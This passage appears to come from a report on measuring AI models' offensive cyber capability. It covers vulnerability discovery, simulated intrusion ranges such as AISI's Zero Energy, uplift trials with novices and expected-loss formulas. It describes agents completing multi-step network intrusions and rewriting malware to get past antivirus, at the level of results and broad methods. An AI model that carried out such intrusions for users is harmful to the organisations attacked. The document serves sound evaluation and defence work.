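The 61 patches don't show how fast maintainers act on OpenAI's reports either. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* says that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. That leaves 360, which is the sum of the 61 patched flaws and the 299 under discussion, so other people seem to have found those 360 independently.

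### Firefox after several searches

OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed the count by rating all 81 as high severity. OpenAI used the model to show that another 30 flaws, already known, were more serious than previously thought. ITPro reports that Mozilla has fixed all 81, but Help Net Security says "many" and Hardwareluxx says more than 60 findings. The more cautious accounts are safer to rely on until Mozilla's security notices list each fix.

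Earlier in the year, Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws before it released Firefox 150. That count isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Cyber's 81, because it isn't limited to high-severity flaws. GPT-6 Cyber's search was also harder, since Mozilla had already repaired what several other models found. When developers test models on real software and fix the flaws each one finds, the next model is left with flaws that are harder to detect.

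The 81 flaws are also a warning to defenders. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, says the browser was already among the world's most scrutinised programs at the start of 2026. If a better model can still find serious flaws in it, one search that finds nothing doesn't show that a program is safe.

### Who did the counting

Severity ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Of the Glasswing flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may sometimes underrate flaws in their own programs, but outside security firms, which have no such motive, also found in May that the model's ratings were often too high. They confirmed a high or critical rating for only 62.4% of the flaws that the model had put at that level.

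Duplicates also inflate the number of findings. By November, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Garrity therefore doubts the company's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Both could be right, depending on how one treats duplicates. A duplicate describes a real flaw, so about 94% of the ledger is genuine if only the withdrawn entries count as errors, but only 5,276 entries, or 72%, are separate flaws.

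Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had a much worse experience. Anthropic sent his team 45 reports, and by early November he had analysed 34 of them. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. This is only one project, and its code has had more scrutiny than most, but an AI developer's average success rate may still be a poor guide to what a particular maintainer will receive.

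### What maintainers say

Stenberg told NPR in April that one AI tool had found more than 100 bugs in curl "in almost magical ways", after people and older tools had checked the code. But KIOS reports that he also said AI was worse at fixing flaws than at finding them, and that maintainers were already short of staff and money.

If other maintainers, like him, spend more time checking reports than writing fixes, AI-written patches will save them less work than one might expect. A good proposed patch helps, and OpenAI calls automatic patch generation "essential", but someone still has to decide whether the program needs the patch. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they need time to design patches. Others have asked for everything at once, and by October Anthropic had sent them nearly 5,000 unverified reports. They get the information sooner but have to check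 it themselves.

Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, is more positive. He told NPR that the kernel's maintainers were overworked before AI and that Mythos Preview "just makes their lives a lot better". His foundation is a Glasswing partner, and he spoke in the week of the launch, when the maintainers had only started to experiment with the model.

According to ITPro, Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which he said "sounds lovely if true". This is the best sign so far that repairs can catch up, though Torvalds doesn't sound certain. Linux also has thousands of developers, far more than most open-source projects.

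In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic thinks this went faster than its open-source work largely because the companies were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to send reports to volunteers and wait for an answer.

### The race between discovery and repair

Schneier argued that finding flaws favours defenders because they fix what they find. One patch can also protect every user, and developers can usually search new code before an attacker sees it.

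The benefit is largest if attackers would have found the same flaws, and there is some evidence that they would. Other people had apparently already found 38% of the exploitable flaws that OpenAI found in Linux. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen a researcher independently discover a flaw that AI tools had already found. Delay is therefore dangerous, because an attacker may find a flaw while it waits for review. The OpenSSH team now publishes fixes more often instead of saving them up.

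Even a patch released quickly protects only those who install it, and it can help attackers find the flaw it fixes. Google has found at least one operation that turns a new patch into a working attack without human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

Suppose a company publishes fixes every 30 days, and attackers need four days to turn one of them into an exploit. An organisation that takes 43 days to install each batch, the median in Verizon's figures, is exposed for 39 days per batch. Attackers can exploit the next batch on day 34, before the organisation has finished installing the first, so it is always exposed to at least one known flaw. An organisation that takes seven days is exposed for three days in every 30, and one that takes three days is never exposed. The example is pessimistic because it assumes that attackers use something from every batch,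 but it shows that publishing fixes faster does little for an organisation that is slow to install them.

Installing fixes quickly has its own risks. A Microsoft security update in April 2026 could make some servers restart repeatedly (Help Net Security, *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast*, 2026), so administrators have good reason to test updates first. They also have far more to test, because Microsoft fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month in 2025 but more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. The software company Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly security updates.

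Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Customers get the patches sooner but have to test them themselves. As Heldt and colleagues found, a patch that stops the original exploit may not stop later ones.

To credit a model with making software safer, an assessor needs to know when users installed working fixes. Firefox users will usually have them much sooner than owners of the many devices that run Linux.

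## Testing whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion

A model that can exploit a flaw can't necessarily carry out a whole intrusion, in which most steps depend on earlier ones. Assessors therefore also test models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt a whole intrusion without harming anyone.

### How failures multiply

Suppose an intrusion has 32 steps, the number in AISI's first corporate range, and an agent has the same chance of success at each. Its chance of completing all of them is:

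- at 95% per step, 0.95^32, or about 19%
- at 99% per step, 0.99^32, or about 72%

Raising the agent's success rate on each step by four percentage points makes it almost four times as likely to finish the intrusion. A small improvement on single tasks can therefore look like a sudden jump on a cyber range.

The formula is only a rough guide, mainly because an agent can retry, as in the earlier ten-step example. A second independent try at every step would raise the 95% agent's chance of finishing to about 92%. But steps also differ in difficulty, and retrying won't help with a step the agent lacks the skill to do. An agent that always manages 31 steps but fails the remaining one 70% of the time completes 30% of its attempts, the same as an agent that succeeds 96.3% of the time at every step. To tell the two apart, testers also need to record where each attempt stopped.

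Long attacks also expose weaknesses that short tests rarely reveal. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done or couldn't recover from simple errors. It concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human involvement, according to TechInformed. That conclusion fit the evidence then, but later tests have made it out of date, at least on simulated networks.

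### AISI's first two ranges

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues tested seven models on two ranges in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). One range, called The Last Ones, is a corporate network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the skills it takes, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The other range simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

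The models came out between August 2024 and February 2026. They were probably GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which all appear in AISI's later chart for the corporate range. The researchers varied the token limit from 10 million to 100 million. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single attempt, at any token budget, completed 22. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need about six hours to complete those 22 steps and 14 hours to complete the whole range. AISI has since estimated 20 hours for the whole range, so these human times are approximate.

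Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. A 59% gain would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, and AISI later reported that it averaged 16 at the larger budget. An operator needs no technical skill to buy more tokens. If the trend continued, a billion tokens would add roughly six more steps, but nobody has shown that it would continue that far.

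Attempts are fairly cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For two open-weight models, it estimates $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at their developers' advertised prices.

A cheap attempt is of little use to an attacker if the model always stops early. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. AISI notes that step counts alone don't show whether a model lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. An attacker could probably fix a planning problem more easily than a missing skill, for example by stepping in whenever the agent got stuck.

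### The first complete intrusions

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18.

GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed two of ten attempts, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later put the figure at three. By then AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed six of ten. In the joint British and American assessment of July, described earlier, the strongest closed models completed six or seven of ten attempts.

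Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was twice as good. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88% (95% confidence intervals). The evidence that Mythos Preview surpassed earlier models is stronger, because six other models had made 40 attempts with the full budget and never finished. The newer checkpoint's result still suggests that a developer can improve a model substantially without renaming it, so an assessment should record which checkpoint was tested.

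The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. It had no defenders and no defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also built the network around a planned sequence of flaws, so there was always a route to the goal.

### Networks with some defences

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a set of ranges from Fudan University in Shanghai that adds some of these obstacles. They tested entry with 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws, 18 of which were zero-days. They built eight company-like networks, with 156 machines in total, to test what happens after entry. Only 43 of the machines are on a route through a network, and the rest are decoys.

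Some of the networks run antivirus software, and some contain honeypots, fake services meant to expose intruders. In some networks, another AI agent plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. Some machines restart during the test, so an attacker who hasn't prepared a way back in loses access to them.

Each of six models made three attempts, knowing only the address where it should start.

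| Model | Entry tasks solved, average | Tasks after entry solved, average | Tasks after entry solved at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Liu and colleagues measured progress after entry by the machines an agent got into, so a model can score 30% without taking over any whole network. The best agents took control of nearly everything on some networks but never got past the first machine on others. The after-entry figures for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 attempts that ended because the model refused to continue.

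The last column shows that the simple formula for retries overestimates success. If GPT-5.5 had a 31.7% chance of solving every task, three attempts would give it a 68% chance of solving each one at least once. It solved 43.9%, probably because its chance of success was high on some tasks and close to zero on others.

Agents often failed to break in because they didn't explore enough of the application. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from an application's starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. When Liu and colleagues told the agents which pages had flaws, one model's success rate rose by almost 22 percentage points.

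After breaking in, agents wasted time on machines with no exploitable weakness and neglected to search the machines they had taken over. The route through one network depended on finding passwords in a company wiki. Agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they missed the rest of the route. An agent built for security testing failed there too.

The defences had mixed results. When antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious program, the agent could often write a variant that got through. But agents repeatedly set off honeypots and triggered warnings in the logs, which an alert security team could have used to stop them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models made real progress but were "not yet reliable autonomous attackers".

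That conclusion applies to the models of June 2026 under tight limits on time and actions. Each attempt could last at most two hours, and an agent could take at most 150 actions to enter an application or 500 to spread through a network. The ranges also left out phishing, cloud services and attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage their computers and accounts.

### Zero Energy

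AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is a Windows network with no planted route to the goal. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, and it is divided into three separately managed parts. Its protections include software on its machines that detects and blocks attacks. To succeed, an agent had to obtain the hash (a scrambled form) of the password for the main administrator account in the research part.

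Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but the difference from Sol is far too large to be chance.

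| Model | Attempts completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* and other press accounts report that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* specifies that this was its fastest attempt, which cost about $50. Even that attempt would have exceeded the two-hour limit in AgentCyberRange.

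The agents had no planned route to discover, so they formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen agents do this on its earlier ranges. It had spent five months building Zero Energy and, according to Engadget, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. An assessor who relies on a hard range for early warning should have a harder one ready.

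Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. A configuration mistake gave the agents direct access to internal services from the start, though they had no login details. The test therefore provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation. This may have helped the agents, which were trying to get a password hash. The machines also lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards.

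If Sol faced the same network, none of this explains why it failed. The comparison between the models is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how often Astra would succeed against a real company.

### Power and water systems

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, has a section of ordinary computers and an industrial section. In the study by Folkerts and colleagues, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the range's seven steps, and no attempt completed more than three.

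Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack the industrial part. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. One simulated plant without defenders can't represent the variety of real plants, but assessors can no longer assume that models can't attack industrial equipment.

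The security company Frenos ran a narrower evaluation, described in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Frenos gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to build a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos counted among the most advanced succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best American open-weight model succeeded 5.2% of the time, and the best foreign one 36.2%.

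The models in this study planned attacks but didn't carry them out. A plan can look complete and still fail when a password is wrong or a safety system shuts the equipment down. A 90% success rate is worrying if the attacker's obstacle is planning, but it matters much less if the obstacle is getting access or knowing how a particular plant behaves.

The results are also hard to check. Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody can compare these scores with the same models' results elsewhere. Sabin's article doesn't explain how Frenos judged the plans, or why some of the most advanced models did so badly. Those models may have refused the task, as models sometimes do in other security tests. Frenos sells security to industrial companies, so it benefits from alarming results, but its simple harness may have lowered the scores.

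Sabin also points out that unexpected traffic or commands can upset industrial systems, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. A count of completed steps, such as AISI gives for Cooling Tower, doesn't measure such disruption. So for industrial targets, testers should also record what the agent did to the equipment, even if it didn't reach its goal.

### What a range leaves out

Every range simplifies, and the simplifications don't all bias the result in the same direction.

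| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Nobody responds to alarms | Too high |
| Noise and failed attempts have no consequences | Too high |
| The agent starts inside the network | Too high, if readers take it as a whole intrusion |
| The builders planted a route to the goal | Too high |
| The developer's safeguards are off | Too high for ordinary users of a closed model |
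| No human attacker helps the agent | Too low |
| The harness is simple or the budget is small | Too low |
| There are no real employees or forgotten old machines | Unclear |
| There are no cloud services | Unclear |

The absence of defenders probably matters most. If each of the 32 steps carries a 5% chance that someone notices the intruder and throws it out, even an agent that never makes a mistake finishes only 19% of the time. Retries help a lot on an undefended network, but on a defended one each retry is another chance to be caught. An agent that needs 64 equally risky actions instead of 32 finishes less than 4% of the time.

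These numbers apply only if somebody is watching and reacts at once. Mandiant found that organisations took a median of 14 days to detect an intruder, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took less than a day, so many organisations would be too slow to stop it. But Mandiant's cases mostly involved human intruders, and an agent that keeps setting off alarms might attract attention sooner. No published range result shows whether slow detection or the extra alarms would matter more.

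A real company may offer more ways in than a tidy simulation, because employees can be tricked and old, forgotten machines often lack fixes. The NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But a large, untidy network also gives the agent more to search, and AgentCyberRange's decoys show how much time that can waste.

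The Straits Times reports that AISI calls its results for the two Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about what the models can do on that range, where a better harness or a human partner could only help. But the success rate isn't necessarily a floor for attacks on real companies, because a good security team could push it well below 100%.

### How to word the conclusion

AISI's report on Mythos Preview is a good example of how to make clear which targets a claim covers. AISI says the model is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended systems.

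Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also says it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He bases this judgement partly on the weak security the NCSC often encounters, and an assessment should keep such judgements separate from what the test measured.

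An assessor could summarise the Zero Energy result like this:

GPT-6.2 Astra obtained an administrator's password hash in all 12 attempts on a small simulated network, at a median cost of $168. Its safeguards were off, and it had access to internal services from the start. The network had automated protection, but nobody responded to alarms. The test did not measure whether the model could break in from outside, avoid a security team or help a human attacker.

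The report should describe failures with the same care. "GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete this range in any attempt" is accurate, but "GPT-5.6 Sol cannot attack hardened networks" goes beyond the evidence. The report should also give the number of attempts, the budget and the point where most attempts stopped.

Results from a range without defenders apply better to some targets than to others. Such a range is a fairly good imitation of the hospital in the earlier example, which had nobody watching its alerts at night. A bank with a security team on duty around the clock would learn much less from the same test, and testers would need a range with people defending it to assess an attack on the bank.

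## Estimating how much a model adds to the risk

Test results show what a model can do, but not how much damage it will add. To estimate that, an assessor has to compare the damage attackers would do with the model to the damage they would do without it, then subtract what defenders gain from it. A mediocre model that gives thousands of people the skill to carry out intrusions can add more risk than an excellent one whose likely users already had that skill.

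Guo and colleagues define marginal risk as the threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional methods of attack. Developers rarely calculate it. Murray and colleagues point out that developers usually check whether a model has reached a certain level of ability and, if it has, apply the safeguards they planned for that case. This process doesn't measure how large the risk is or how much of it the safeguards remove.

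### RAND's trial with chatbots

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people, withhold it from similar people, and compare the results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants were novices and people with technical skills. Half could use chatbots such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI. Both groups had eight hours for three complete attacks, which involved network operations, operating-system exploits, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

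Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't mean the true effect was zero. If 8 of 40 people finish an attack without AI and 15 of 40 finish it with AI, the difference is about 18 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 37, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

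AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them with every later step. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't statistically significant either. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

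How much a chatbot helps also depends on the user's expertise. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes teams that planned to work alongside an AI assistant but handed it whole tasks once they were under pressure. Experts wrote detailed prompts and did better than novices, whose prompts were poor. Some novices repeated the same prompts, hoping for a better answer.

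Biologists found a similar gap between the information chatbots can provide and what novices can do with it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial with 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI completed a laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. But novices still have to do laboratory work by hand, whereas an agent can do computer work for them.

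### The same tasks with an agent

RAND researchers later repeated the cyber challenges with Claude Code, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. The agent needed little guidance, and a person stepped in mainly when a process hung.

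Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that technical people using chatbots failed to carry out in 2025. They think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

This is strong evidence that the tasks no longer require much skill, but weaker evidence about novices. The researchers repeated the tasks themselves rather than rerunning the trial, and someone who has designed a challenge may notice that an agent is stuck sooner than a beginner would. They also changed two things at once, replacing the chatbot with an agent and older models with newer ones. In at least one case, a model used the progress a different model had made on the target, saving time and money, so some of the times and costs may understate what it takes to start from scratch. RAND treats this case as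 a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

RAND itself warns that tests of offence alone leave out how AI helps defenders. The challenges had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues think future tests should include people who can detect and respond to an attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

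A new controlled trial could give one group of novices an agent, a second group a chatbot and a third only a search engine. This would separate the effect of the agent from the effect of newer models, and show how many novices fail to install the agent or give up after a refusal. The researchers could also vary whether the defenders had AI. If attackers succeeded in 10% of attempts when neither side had AI, 30% when only the attackers had it and 18% when both did, then testing only the attackers with AI would show a gain of 20 percentage points, when the net gain was 8.

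Trials are expensive, and as Murray and colleagues note, nobody can run a realistic one with the most capable state hackers or with a model that doesn't exist yet. Their results also go out of date quickly. By the time RAND published its chatbot trial in May 2026, the agents it had tested in April had already made the results out of date.

### A simple formula for expected loss

Trials measure how well people attack, but the damage also depends on how many people attack and how often. A simple model multiplies four factors:

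Expected yearly loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × loss per success

In the invented example below, 100 criminal groups each spend $100,000 a year on attacks. Without the model, an attempt costs them $2,000. One version of the model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Another cuts the cost of an attempt to $400 but succeeds slightly less often than the people it replaces.

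| Case | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 50 | 10% | $200,000 | $100 million |
| Better attempts | 100 | 50 | 20% | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Cheaper attempts | 100 | 250 | 8% | $200,000 | $400 million |
| Cheaper attempts, and defenders use the model too | 100 | 250 | 4% | $200,000 | $200 million |

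The cheap, clumsy version adds $300 million a year in losses, three times as much as the version that doubles the success rate. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so an attacker who already succeeds 60% of the time can't double that rate. The number of attempts has no such limit, although groups eventually run short of victims. In the last row, defenders halve the success rate, which removes two-thirds of the added loss.

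RAND's results mostly concern the first factor, because they suggest that people who previously couldn't attack now can. If 50 new groups joined the 100 in the third row and attacked equally well, the expected loss would rise to $600 million.

The result also depends on what "no model" means. If a free open-weight model already allows 200 attempts per group at the same 8%, the loss is $320 million before the new model appears, and the new model adds only $80 million. That is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to release one model. But if every developer makes only this comparison, a series of releases can add several hundred million dollars in losses even though each one seems to add little. An assessment should therefore report both the increase over existing models and the increase over no AI.

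### When one flaw hits many victims

The formula gives an average, which is a reasonable summary if attacks succeed or fail independently but can be badly misleading if many victims share a flaw.

Suppose 10,000 companies would each lose $200,000 in a successful attack. If each company has an independent 1% chance of suffering one each year, the total loss averages $20 million a year, and in 95% of years it is between $16 million and $24 million. If all the companies instead run the same program, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone exploits a flaw in it to attack them all at once, the average is still $20 million, but the loss is $2 billion in about one year out of 100 and zero in the rest.

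Past losses are little help in the second case. There is an 82% chance (0.99^20) that 20 years of records contain no such attack, so an assessor who relied on them would probably estimate the risk at zero. The $2 billion may also be too low, because concentrated losses are harder to recover from. A decision-maker needs to know the chance of exceeding some large loss, such as $1 billion, as well as the average loss.

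AI could make shared flaws more common among companies that use agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many businesses. Several contributors work for insurers, which can collect premiums from thousands of customers for years and still fail if all of them claim at once. Trout and colleagues also warn that risk models based on past claims will lag behind a technology that changes this fast.

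### SaferAI's attempt to put numbers on the risk

One of the first systematic attempts to fill in such a formula is the one by Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI. Their nine scenarios use the same four factors, and they divide the chance of success into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The chances multiply, as in the earlier 32-step example:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

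They ask how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did, because an attacker who has already gained high privileges will find it easier to move to other machines. They set reconnaissance and preparation at 100%, since an attack can't begin without them.

Their fullest example is the ransomware scenario that resembles the hospital attack, in which about ten criminals target a small or medium-sized company. These are their estimates for a world without useful AI:

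| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Exploring the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
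| Keeping control of the malicious code | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Multiplying the most likely values for each step gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, or about 128 successful attacks a year worldwide. The chance would be 0.1% if every step were at its low value and 43% if every step were at its high value. The steps are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but the uncertainty is large even before accounting for AI.

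The figure of ten groups rests on several assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminals or groups that rent ransomware, and assume that roughly a third are teams of this size. They then estimate what share attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through a software flaw. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, getting 150 from the group's working time, 350 from past victims and 400 from how often the group would need a success to stay motivated, and chose 200. The estimate of 350 assumes that about 10% of attempts succeed. It would be about 550 with the 6.4% success rate from their own table.

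Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to estimate what AI adds to the risk. They saw tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and estimated how each factor would change if an AI could solve those tasks. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident the expert was that the true value lay between those two. The experts revised their answers after discussing them in a workshop. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses.

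*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this reliance on experts by pointing out that many AI risks have no history to learn from and that the US nuclear regulator uses expert judgement for power plants. But the nine experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more as the tasks got harder. Some gave narrow ranges even when their best guesses were far from everyone else's. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it.

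The human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by playing five kinds of security specialist, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. When Murray and colleagues compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's.

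According to the AI-based estimates, the best models of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The risk fell in espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI's explanation was that current tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The fall also has a statistical reason. Murray and colleagues model quantities with a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the baseline for some quantity is 10, with limits of 1 and 40, its mean is 13.5. If the AI then gives a best guess of 11, with limits of 8 and 14, the mean falls to 11 even though the best guess went up.

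The number of attempts per group was never the main cause of an increase, which seems to contradict the invented example above. The AI's explanation was that more attacks attract the police and need more infrastructure. These are real constraints, but the estimator tended to give low values for quantities, so this result is weak evidence that extra attempts don't matter.

Murray and colleagues leave out how defenders might respond, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. They also assume that attackers have full access to the model, and they don't model rare, extreme losses separately. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The method is still useful because it shows which numbers people disagree about, and a critic can replace any of them.

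### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Guo and colleagues argued in 2025 that attackers would gain more from AI in the short term, but that a coordinated effort could eventually favour defenders. They found that AI was already involved in large-scale deception, and cited increases of 135% in social engineering and 260% in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT, though AI may not have caused these increases. Most AI attacks on software, by contrast, existed only in research. Defenders used AI to detect threats but rarely to sort or fix vulnerabilities. That has changed now that Anthropic and OpenAI use agents to find flaws and propose patches, but repair still lags because maintainers can't keep up with the vulnerability reports.

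There is less direct evidence of what defenders gain from models. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) analysed a ten-month trial in which 45 security analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or about seven a month each. They mostly wanted help with routine tasks such as interpreting technical data and editing text. The analysts found some use for an older model, but we can't tell from the number of questions whether they stopped more attacks.

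Many of the general arguments come in opposing pairs. For example, Lohn lists both that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence. Both are true, but of different parts of an attack. An intruder can try many ways in and needs only one to work, but must then complete a whole series of steps inside. AI helps with the first part by reducing the effort each attempt takes, and with the second by making each step more reliable. Defenders can observe their own networks and decide how to build them, and AI can strengthen both advantages. But they have to keep services running, so they can't accept as many mistakes as an attacker can.

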